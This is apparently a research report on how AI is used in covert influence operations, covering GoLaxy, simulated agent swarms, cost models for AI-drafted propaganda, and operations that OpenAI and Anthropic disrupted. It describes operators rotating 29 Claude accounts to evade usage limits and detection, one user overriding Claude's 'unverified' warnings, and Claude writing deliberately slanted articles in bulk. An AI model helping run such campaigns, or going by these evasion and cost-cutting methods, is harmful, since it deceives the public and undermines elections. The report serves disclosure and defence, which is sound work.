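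Somebody has to write the shared playbook and pass it on, so operators who have no contact with each other may still be working under someone's direction. The playbook can also expose the link between them. Members of the MEK-linked network shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but Anthropic found the same playbook in all of their workspaces.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

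Much of the concern about AI personas comes from leaked internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, followed a link to the papers in April 2025. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* is a public archive of the material, which runs to 399 pages. An employee in a dispute over pay and conditions appears to have leaked it, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

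In the papers, GoLaxy describes a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The company says it collects millions of posts from Chinese and Western platforms, uses them to build profiles of individuals, and produces content tailored to each person it targets. Goldstein told The Record that sorting an audience by 10 or 20 variables had seemed good enough ten years earlier, whereas GoLaxy proposed a persona made for one person. The company also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump. The papers don't show how detailed the politicians' profiles are or what GoLaxy does with them.

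The GoLaxy papers describe influence campaigns by the company. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages playing down public opposition to the law. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, with little apparent effect. In December 2023, it recommended messages for exploiting divisions among Taiwanese voters. The New York Times could not tell from the papers whether GoLaxy's GoPro system had generated or distributed any propaganda automatically, or whether the technology could do everything the company promised. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

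Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson went further in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), writing that GoLaxy "has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan". The dates make this hard to accept as a statement about AI personas. Most of the papers are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong campaign began about two years before ChatGPT was released, so it is poor evidence of what GoLaxy can do with today's language models. The company's public platform has since started using the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that doesn't show that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek to run fake accounts.

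GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and said it was independent of the government. After The New York Times contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work for the government from its website. Former US officials said that American intelligence had confirmed GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese security agencies. The evidence for the company's links to the state is stronger than the evidence for what its software can do. James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese information operations, called the company "incredibly important" but told the newspaper that "information operations are harder than they sound" and doubted whether China could do what it said it could.

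The Vanderbilt team later looked for GoLaxy's methods in a study of Taiwan in October and November 2026. It found accounts that AI ran wholly or partly, but no evidence of messages aimed at individuals, according to Webindia123. GoLaxy may also be less unusual than the leak suggested. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes it as one of many firms in a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion for profit, mainly within China.

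### The AI swarms argument

In a 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of "AI swarms", groups of agents that keep stable identities and work towards a common goal. *IO Factory*, by Olejnik and colleagues including Schroeder, restates the argument. Language models have made fluent, tailored text cheap to produce. Connecting the models to memory, tools and platform accounts lets each agent stay in character for months and adjust to the reactions it gets. The agents can write in different voices and join a discussion at different times while all promoting the same idea. Readers may then mistake the campaign for a consensus, and an investigator who examines one post or one account at a time will find nothing unusual.

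This requires agents to coordinate without a person directing each one. Orlando and colleagues tested whether agents would do so on a simulated network resembling X. Ten "operator" agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, whose profiles came from real Twitter users in 2020. Half of the ordinary agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. In the first setting, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met in a private channel every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and another agent compiled the proposals into a ranked strategy. Each setting ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

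| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity between posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what pairs of agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% | – |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
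| Comments by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | – |

Giving the operation's agents a list of their teammates had most of the effect of holding regular strategy meetings. Operators could put such a list in an instruction file, so this result is directly relevant to real networks. But even when the agents did not know who their teammates were, 82 per cent of their re-shares were of one another's posts, presumably because they were all promoting a hashtag that nobody else was using at the start. Better coordination brought more re-shares from ordinary agents, but it did not bring more comments or a more varied audience.

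The experiment supports the claim that agents can organise themselves. It gives less support to the claim that they would be hard to notice, because the operator agents' posts resembled one another far more than the ordinary agents' posts did, and the resemblance grew slightly with coordination. Someone running such a campaign could tell the agents to vary their approach, but Orlando and colleagues did not test this. They used 50 agents and three runs per setting, and did not test some of the differences for statistical significance.

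*IO Factory* is much larger. Olejnik and colleagues simulated 10,000 civilians, with and without 1,000 operators, in 13 matched pairs of runs. A manager agent gave the operators private guidance, and the campaign passed through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Each civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for beliefs such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model acting as judge rated it, and the score changed by

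persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's openness to change × a weight for repetition × a rate for the topic × the direction of the post × the judge's confidence.

The campaign's effect is the average change with operators minus the average change without them. Trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. In a separate set of runs, trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant, but the formula largely determines their direction, because it assumes that a persuasive post from a trusted source shifts the reader's views. Olejnik and colleagues therefore say that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The operators were also unusually numerous, with one for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had some contact with them. The Malaysian platform had roughly as many accounts as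 there were operators, but in a country of more than 30 million people.

Outside simulations, investigators have observed several features of a swarm separately. Accounts in Taiwan stayed in character for months. The MEK-linked agent retained its instructions, worked without constant direction and joined conversations with real people. In Bangladesh, one person used a program that called Claude to produce invented news in fixed batches, with little further supervision. But the program followed a set routine, and people in the MEK-linked network approved the material. Anthropic describes no influence operation in which agents chose a strategy together or divided the work among themselves. AI also hasn't replaced older methods everywhere. According to Jao, a Chinese network aimed at Taiwan, which Meta reported in March 2026, seems to have relied on manual coordination.

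A successful swarm would be hard to recognise from its posts, so the lack of a confirmed case on social media is weak evidence that none exists. AI providers are more likely to find one, but only if it runs on models they host.

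## What AI saves in labour and money

Running personas by hand takes many paid staff. Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) cites press reports that the Internet Research Agency had 600 employees in 2014 and a budget of about $10 million, half of it probably for wages. At the height of the agency's campaign around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model can draft that many short posts in an hour. An operator's savings depend mainly on how much checking the drafts still need.

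### The cost of a usable post

Musser's reasoning fits into two short formulas. A writer who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs

w / L

per post. With AI, the model writes drafts and a person approves or discards them. If c is the price of a draft, R the number of drafts a person can review in an hour, and p the share of drafts that are good enough to post, then each usable post costs

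(c + w/R) / p.

Dividing by p spreads the cost of the discarded drafts over the ones that the operator posts.

Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and writes five posts an hour, so each post costs $2.00. The same person can review 50 AI-generated drafts an hour, and generating each one costs one cent. Each draft then costs 21 cents, including 20 cents for the review. A usable post costs $0.84 if a quarter of the drafts are usable, and $0.23 if nine in ten are.

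Setting the two costs equal and solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = L/R + cL/w.

In the example this is 0.10 + 0.005, so AI saves money once slightly more than one draft in ten is usable. Nearly all of this threshold comes from L/R, the ratio of people's writing speed to their reviewing speed. The example assumes that people review ten times as fast as they write, which is generous. The next table changes only the speed of review.

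| Drafts reviewed per hour | Break-even share of usable drafts | Cost per post if 25% are usable | Cost per post if 90% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.5% | $4.04 | $1.12 |
| 30 | 17.2% | $1.37 | $0.38 |
| 50 | 10.5% | $0.84 | $0.23 |

A slow reviewer with an unreliable model costs twice as much as a person writing everything by hand.

### Musser's estimates

Musser took figures for wages and output from reporting on Russian troll farms. Job advertisements, and an offer that the troll farm Cyber Front Z made to a journalist, suggested pay of between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. Staff wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour. There was no direct evidence of how fast people review AI drafts, so Musser drew on studies of programmers who use AI and assumed that people review between two and ten times as fast as they write. The price of an AI draft ranged from $0.0006 to $0.024.

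Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a post written by hand cost 44 cents, and AI broke even when about 25 per cent of drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51 per cent. If three-quarters of drafts were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million tweets, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them. The interval for the dollar saving is very wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

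Few operators work on that scale. Musser estimated from the data Twitter released between 2018 and 2021 that networks linked to only three countries, Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, had posted more than 10 million tweets each. Many of the Saudi tweets were automated quotations from the Quran, which already cost almost nothing to produce. At Musser's average saving of about 30 cents a post, a campaign of 100,000 posts would save about $30,000.

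The figures for the Internet Research Agency are another reason for caution. A team of 400 that publishes 1,000 items a week produces two and a half items per person. At Musser's slowest writing speed, five people could write 1,000 posts in a 40-hour week. Either the weekly count left out much of the agency's output, or its staff spent most of their time on other work, such as making memes and running personas and groups. If most of their time went to other work, faster writing would have saved much less than the size of the payroll suggests.

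Some organisations also have little reason to cut costs. Musser expects commercial firms to adopt AI sooner than government departments, whose managers may gain status from having more staff. If a state trained its own model from scratch, at an assumed cost of $4.6 million, it would need to publish about 410 million posts before this became cheaper than adapting a free model. One study estimated that the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year, but officials scattered across many offices write them, so no single office would recover the investment.

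### Prices in 2026

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. When Musser wrote, GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output. OpenAI now charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive flagship model, and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40. The best models therefore cost nearly as much per token as GPT-4 did, though they can do far more, and the cheap ones cost about a hundredth as much. Prices at the lower end are still falling. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by roughly 80 per cent, while cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies.

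Customers pay for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. At OpenAI's prices, a 40-token post written from 1,000 tokens of instructions costs about 1.2 cents with Astra and about a hundredth of a cent with Luna. The one cent in the worked example is therefore close to the price of an expensive model like Astra. If nine in ten drafts were still usable, switching to Luna would reduce the cost of a post from 23.3 to 22.2 cents. If only eight in ten were usable, a post would cost 25 cents and the switch would lose money.

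Cheap models matter more where wages are very low. At the bottom of Musser's range, a worker who writes 25 comments an hour for $1.41 costs less than six cents per comment. At that wage, Musser's highest price for a draft, 2.4 cents, would add 43 percentage points to the break-even share. Luna's price adds about 0.2, so AI now saves money even for the troll farms that pay the least. A provider's ban would add to the cost, though operators can avoid that added cost by moving to an open-weight model.

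The reviewer's time is now the main expense left to cut. Olejnik (2025) tested whether a model could also review the drafts in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*. Four small models on ordinary computers wrote 11,520 replies to discussions from a Reddit debating forum, in the voices of eight personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter. Another model on the same kind of hardware scored how well each reply fitted its persona, with no human raters. In the formula, the cost of a second model call replaces w/R. If that call also costs a cent, a usable post costs 8 cents even when only a quarter of the drafts pass.

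Olejnik concludes that fully automated production is within reach. The experiment shows that the whole process can run without a hosted model or a human reviewer. It is weaker evidence that the output is good, because Olejnik did not compare the scores with human ratings, and the model that assigned them was a version of one of the four models that wrote the output.

### A Russia-linked site before and after AI

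The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the site's adoption of AI to 20 September 2023. Before then, the site copied articles word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From that date, the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched other outlets' stories. One of the first rewritten articles carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

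Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. They chose that period because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the effect. Articles also covered a wider range of topics, and the average score on a measure of how many subjects an article touches rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

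The site had not been paying people to write original articles, so AI probably did not save it money on wages. Copying costs very little, but it works only if somebody else has published a story with the right slant. With AI, the operators could take a Fox News report or a Russian-language article and have the model add the slant. Leaked notes in the published text show that they asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government. They also had the model score source articles for importance, which presumably helped them choose what to rewrite.

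The extra volume did not noticeably reduce quality. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change, and Wack and colleagues found no significant difference in how persuasive or credible readers rated them. They caution that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time. They had no information on the operation's spending, so the study measures output and cannot confirm Musser's dollar estimates.

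The operators published the leaked notes because nobody reviewed the drafts. For some wages, a reviewer could have read each article and deleted the notes. Instead, the notes revealed the operators' methods, and researchers used them to date the switch.

### One operator in Bangladesh

An influence operation in Bangladesh used a program that called Claude in fixed batches to automate most of the human work. Anthropic traced the operation to a single user in Gaibandha District, in the north of the country, who promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image-generator prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, the equivalent of 100 batches.

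The operator wanted the material for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural party supporters who could not read well. The text had to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. Because the stories were fiction, nobody needed to check them against a source, and almost any fluent draft would have been usable. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the YouTube uploads.

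Generating 100 batches of text would cost $80 at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, if each batch took 20,000 tokens of output. A person writing one story an hour would need more than seven working weeks for the 300 stories alone. But the operator still had other work to do, including rotating through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic found videos matching the output on several channels and rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale, but found no sign of an audience beyond those channels. It also found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the operation.

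AI also saves labour that the cost per post does not include. In the Central African radio operation, the user had Claude write job descriptions and employment contracts, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Anthropic thinks some of the operations would otherwise have needed a staffed office for such work.

### Accounts, phone numbers and distribution

Musser's estimates cover only the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing its content, and a language model cannot supply the phone numbers that platforms require for registration.

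Operators can buy access to those numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to pass a platform's text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 for a Japanese number, $0.26 for an American one and $0.08 for a Russian one. Japan requires photo identification and its SIM cards are expensive. Across countries, a verification cost about 10 cents for X and about a dollar for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. The first seller's failure rate multiplies the price of a working account by almost five, just as unusable drafts raise the price of a post.

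"The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, said in The Jerusalem Post. Verifying a thousand X accounts, about as many as the Malaysian platform managed, would cost $100 at 10 cents each. Demand can still raise prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election without readers noticing.

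Keeping an account is harder than opening one. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake engagement for harmless test posts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). Five weeks later, seven platforms had removed an average of 50 per cent of the accounts that delivered it, compared with 13 per cent in the 2024 test. X had removed 82 per cent and TikTok 4 per cent. Replacing an account that only gives likes costs a few cents. AI can write the posts for a persona with months of history, but replacing that persona still takes months.

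Operators can also distribute a post widely and make it look popular for little money, but few of the people who see it will respond. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that €10 could buy 156,000 fake views on X. They also ran advertisements through purchased accounts, which cost €130 and brought 206,234 views but only 200 likes, about one per thousand views. They bought 17,442 fake comments on the advertisements for a further €121.

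### Whether cheaper content brings more influence

If text is a small part of an operation's budget, making it cheaper changes little. Suppose that for each post, an operator spends $2 on writing and $8 on accounts and distribution. Cutting the cost of writing to 23 cents, as in the worked example, reduces the total by 18 per cent, from $10 to $8.23. The operator could spend the savings on more posts, but each would also need an account and an audience.

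Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one American voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. The chatbot therefore saves about a quarter to a half, much less than AI can save on the text alone. They also judged that ordinary campaigning was far easier to expand, because a chatbot persuades only people who agree to talk to it. These estimates date from early 2025 and concern open campaigning, whereas a covert operator has the extra expense of hiding. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with real campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative. That would lower the cost per voter persuaded, but not the cost of reaching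 each voter.

LKM Company's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Recorded Future (2025) counted more than 300 websites created by CopyCop, a Russian network that now runs open-source models, but saw only marginal improvements in its methods. Across Anthropic's nine cases, radio and television stations with existing audiences had the widest genuine reach.

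Posting in large volumes can help an operator in two ways. It can drown out a discussion, even if the posts are mediocre. It can also make a claim seem truer through repetition, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that campaigns that post one message repeatedly exploit this effect, and AI-written variations could do the same. But repetition works only if the operator reaches the same people more than once.

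DC Weekly reached a large audience, though probably not through its thousands of rewritten articles. Wack and colleagues think these served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. The operators used it to publish more than a dozen carefully invented stories, most about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story's false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

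## Fake newsrooms, think tanks and journalists

The operators of DC Weekly published invented stories under a name that sounded like a newspaper's. The name matters because few readers can check a claim about a foreign president's yachts, so they judge it partly by its source. Journalists and politicians are also more willing to cite a newspaper or research institute than an anonymous account. Fake news sites and think tank sites can also outlast fake accounts, because no social media platform can take down a website.

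Fluent text alone doesn't bring this credibility. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo thought AI let operators produce more content but didn't help with the harder task of getting it to people in a believable way (Michigan Public, 2024). By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations. Those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

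Operators build a front by choosing a name and an address, listing experts or reporters, filling a website with articles, and setting up social media accounts to promote it. They then try to get real outlets to publish or cite the material.

### The LKM network

Within ten weeks in mid-2025, the French advertising agency LKM Company registered domains for about 70 sites that posed as independent local newsrooms. It published articles under the names of invented reporters and gave each site a matching account on X. At least 250 commenting accounts in its network then spread links to the sites.

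The writing was almost entirely automatic. The operators' software sent Claude prompts that specified each article's length, layout and number of links to other pages on the same site, usually three or four. Claude returned every article in the same machine-readable format, so the software could publish it directly. The operators designed the articles to raise their sites in search results. The network had at least 8,913 articles, or roughly 127 per site.

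Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. Anthropic found three recurring kinds of manipulation in the rewritten articles. The operators had Claude turn one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. For example, a mining contract could be presented as a triumph for the government on one site and a giveaway to foreigners on another. They also had Claude add a political angle to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated regions without their original context. The targets included the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found no consistent politics behind the choice of targets and concluded that the network took whichever side a customer was paying for.

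The automation also exposed the network. On 11 September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region. All the sites also ran on shared hosting linked to a single account.

Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, though only 318 articles, less than 4 per cent of the total, were about the country. They typically supported its government's position on mineral deals and on Rwanda. Congo seems to have come first, since most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the early weeks had ties to the country. Many of the other articles may have been filler to make the sites look like newsrooms, as Wack and colleagues concluded about DC Weekly, or may have been written for other customers.

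### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that ChatGPT users in Russia promoted, was a single, far more detailed front. Its website, registered in February 2025, gave a street address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, found at least three of the Council's current and former experts on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that two other listed scholars had died before the institute was founded. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

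Most of the articles were copied from other people's scholarship. In a sample of 36, 34 were copies, and OpenAI found that some of these were years old and others carried the wrong author's name. The site credited a paper on migration governance to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and illustrated it with a photograph from a 2017 conference page. The paper came from the Migration Policy Institute and has three authors, one of whom is Kate Hooper. OpenAI thinks the operators wanted authentic content but wanted to hide its source. The similar names also suggest a careless mix-up in this case.

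Copied scholarship made the site look serious and surrounded the institute's own product, a "sovereignty index" that rated countries. The index presented Russia favourably, and the institute published reports based on it that attacked France, Germany and the European Union. In one subtler report, the institute gave the United States the highest score in the world, then accused President Trump of surrendering some of that autonomy on a visit to Beijing.

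ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts but none of these articles or reports. Most of the posts were in English, and the operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They also had it write replies to real Substack users, usually ending with a request to follow the institute. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels and asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. OpenAI's evidence shows only that the operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute, although Brandt writes that they used it to build the institute.

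Some of the website's text was probably machine-translated. An article about Germany's "traffic-light" coalition called it the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light from Russian and other Slavic languages. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the operators also tried to place made-up papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

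The institute denies that it is a front. In a reply published in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, it said it "operates in Israel, publishes original research and analytical materials", and keeps an open-access library of works on sovereignty. In another statement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, it argued that outsiders' use of its name or publications was not in itself evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

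Anyone can indeed promote an institute without its knowledge, but OpenAI found that accounts with the institute's name and logo had posted ChatGPT's text, and that its Substack account had posted the replies. Being an open-access library would explain why the site holds other people's articles, but not why it credits them to the wrong authors. After OpenAI published its findings, somebody changed the name on the migration paper from Howell to Hooper. Nobody signed the statement, and the institute lists no founder or leader.

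OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have submitted articles and attended conferences for the institute, but it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Operation Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more cases. In the first, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which had real employees but a fictitious leader, "Mia Clark". The centre presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports about wages, hiring and firing, so OpenAI judged that they controlled the centre and were not merely watching it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

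Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. The available evidence indicated that the employees did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI called the centre the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted.

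Employees who don't know who they work for are useful to an operator. They are local and write like local people, they have real names and careers that an editor can check, and they cannot reveal who the sponsor is. The centre therefore needed AI less than the Burke Institute or LKM's newsrooms did. OpenAI compared it to a 2020 operation in which Russians linked to the Internet Research Agency ran a supposedly independent news outlet, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, so it is less clear why they wanted research on Indian migrants. They may have been building credibility to use later.

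The same operators also forged material, some of it with AI. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

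The hoax that spread furthest relied on ordinary impersonation. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whom many Ukrainians admire and many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. Because of that response, OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given.

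The operators' reports to their superiors were unreliable, and some took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, so OpenAI checked whether such stories had appeared. The false claims also make the operators harder to identify. They said they were behind a false story about President Milei of Argentina buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's influence work, and the operators may have been taking credit for Politology's work. They also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to it. Anthropic had linked the user behind the Central African radio operation to Politology.

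### Operation Bogus Bylines

In an operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, operators in Iran invented journalists and offered their work to existing outlets instead of building an institution. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) describes seven invented authors, most with biographies that placed them in the United States. The operators gave them accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks, so an editor who looked up a name would have found a profile.

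They wrote to ChatGPT in Persian, using it to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under the seven names, in roughly a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

One of the seven was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a Hoskins column that warned Americans about the consequences of the war. The Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida weekly, printed the column with a portrait of the author. According to *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI's verification tool showed that the company's image software had made the portrait.

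The total of almost 100 includes republished copies and articles that the operators could post themselves. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the authors and has since taken down their author pages. Hoskins also appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in its community section, where anyone can post without prior review by staff. An article that an editor read and accepted is better evidence that the persona was convincing than one that needed no approval.

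The name of another author, "Michael Harrison", had surfaced in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. That might have warned an editor, but the name is common, and a search would have turned up many real people who share it.

ChatGPT helped more here than in Dark Clark. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that it gave the operators English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. It is less certain how much of the articles ChatGPT wrote. Сизов calls them AI-generated, while NPR and Bot Mutiny say the operators used ChatGPT to refine them, which implies that the operators already had drafts.

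The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the comments presented the United States as an aggressor, Iran as a victim that stood up to pressure, and Israel as an unreliable ally. They received few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm for a client, but identified neither.

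### Russian state-media desks

Russian state media have staff, offices and an audience, but readers know who owns them, so a claim is more convincing if it also seems to come from another source. Anthropic removed four accounts belonging to people who used Claude in editorial work at such outlets, including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT.

One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and posts by opposition politicians, and had it turn them into articles in Russian. Sputnik Moldova published the articles on its Telegram channel. In one example that Anthropic traced, the Telegram post drew about 2,000 views. RIA Novosti then ran headlines with slightly different wording, and other pro-Kremlin publications republished its article. A reader who saw the claim in several places could mistake the repetition for confirmation, although every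 version came from the same source.

The same user spread invented and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Claude sometimes objected to unsupported material. In one case tied to Russian state media, it marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

A contractor with links to Russia took material from Telegram channels and had Claude write it up in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. A presenter and producer at Sputnik supervised the work. The contractor also supplied it to A Toda Potencia, a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented the Kremlin's arguments as local commentary.

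The operators of Malaysia Pulse, the fake news site attached to the Turkish vendor's election platform, republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua. They removed the attribution so that the articles looked like independent Malaysian journalism. They also copied real Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times, and published it under invented names.

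Anthropic could match some of Claude's text to published material, including a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was identical. It could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude. The desks had professional editors before they had AI, and Claude let each employee produce more.

### What operators left to AI

OpenAI concluded that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. In most of these cases, operators used AI for ordinary office tasks, such as translating, correcting English and writing reports for a manager. People invented the institutions, listed experts without asking them, recruited the researchers and impersonated the education authority.

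LKM's network is the clearest exception. Claude slanted the same story in opposite directions, in bulk, and that slanting was itself the deception. Dark Clark's forged documents are another exception, though OpenAI found that making fakes was a minority of the work those operators gave ChatGPT. The difference may come from the number of fronts. One person can maintain a think tank by copying articles or hiring researchers, but 70 newsrooms need more text than a small agency could write.

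The pattern may also partly reflect the limits of the evidence, because OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. It could rule out its own models as the source of the Burke Institute's articles, but another company's AI may have written or translated some of them. Operators who expect a hosted model to refuse a forgery have a reason to make it elsewhere and use ChatGPT only for work that looks harmless.

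Much of that work looks harmless. A request to improve an article about the war with Iran reads the same whether it comes from a real freelance writer or from the people behind Ervin B. Hoskins. Internal reports are far more revealing, because the writer has to explain to a superior what the operation did and why. Linvill thinks the Russian operators used ChatGPT as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught.

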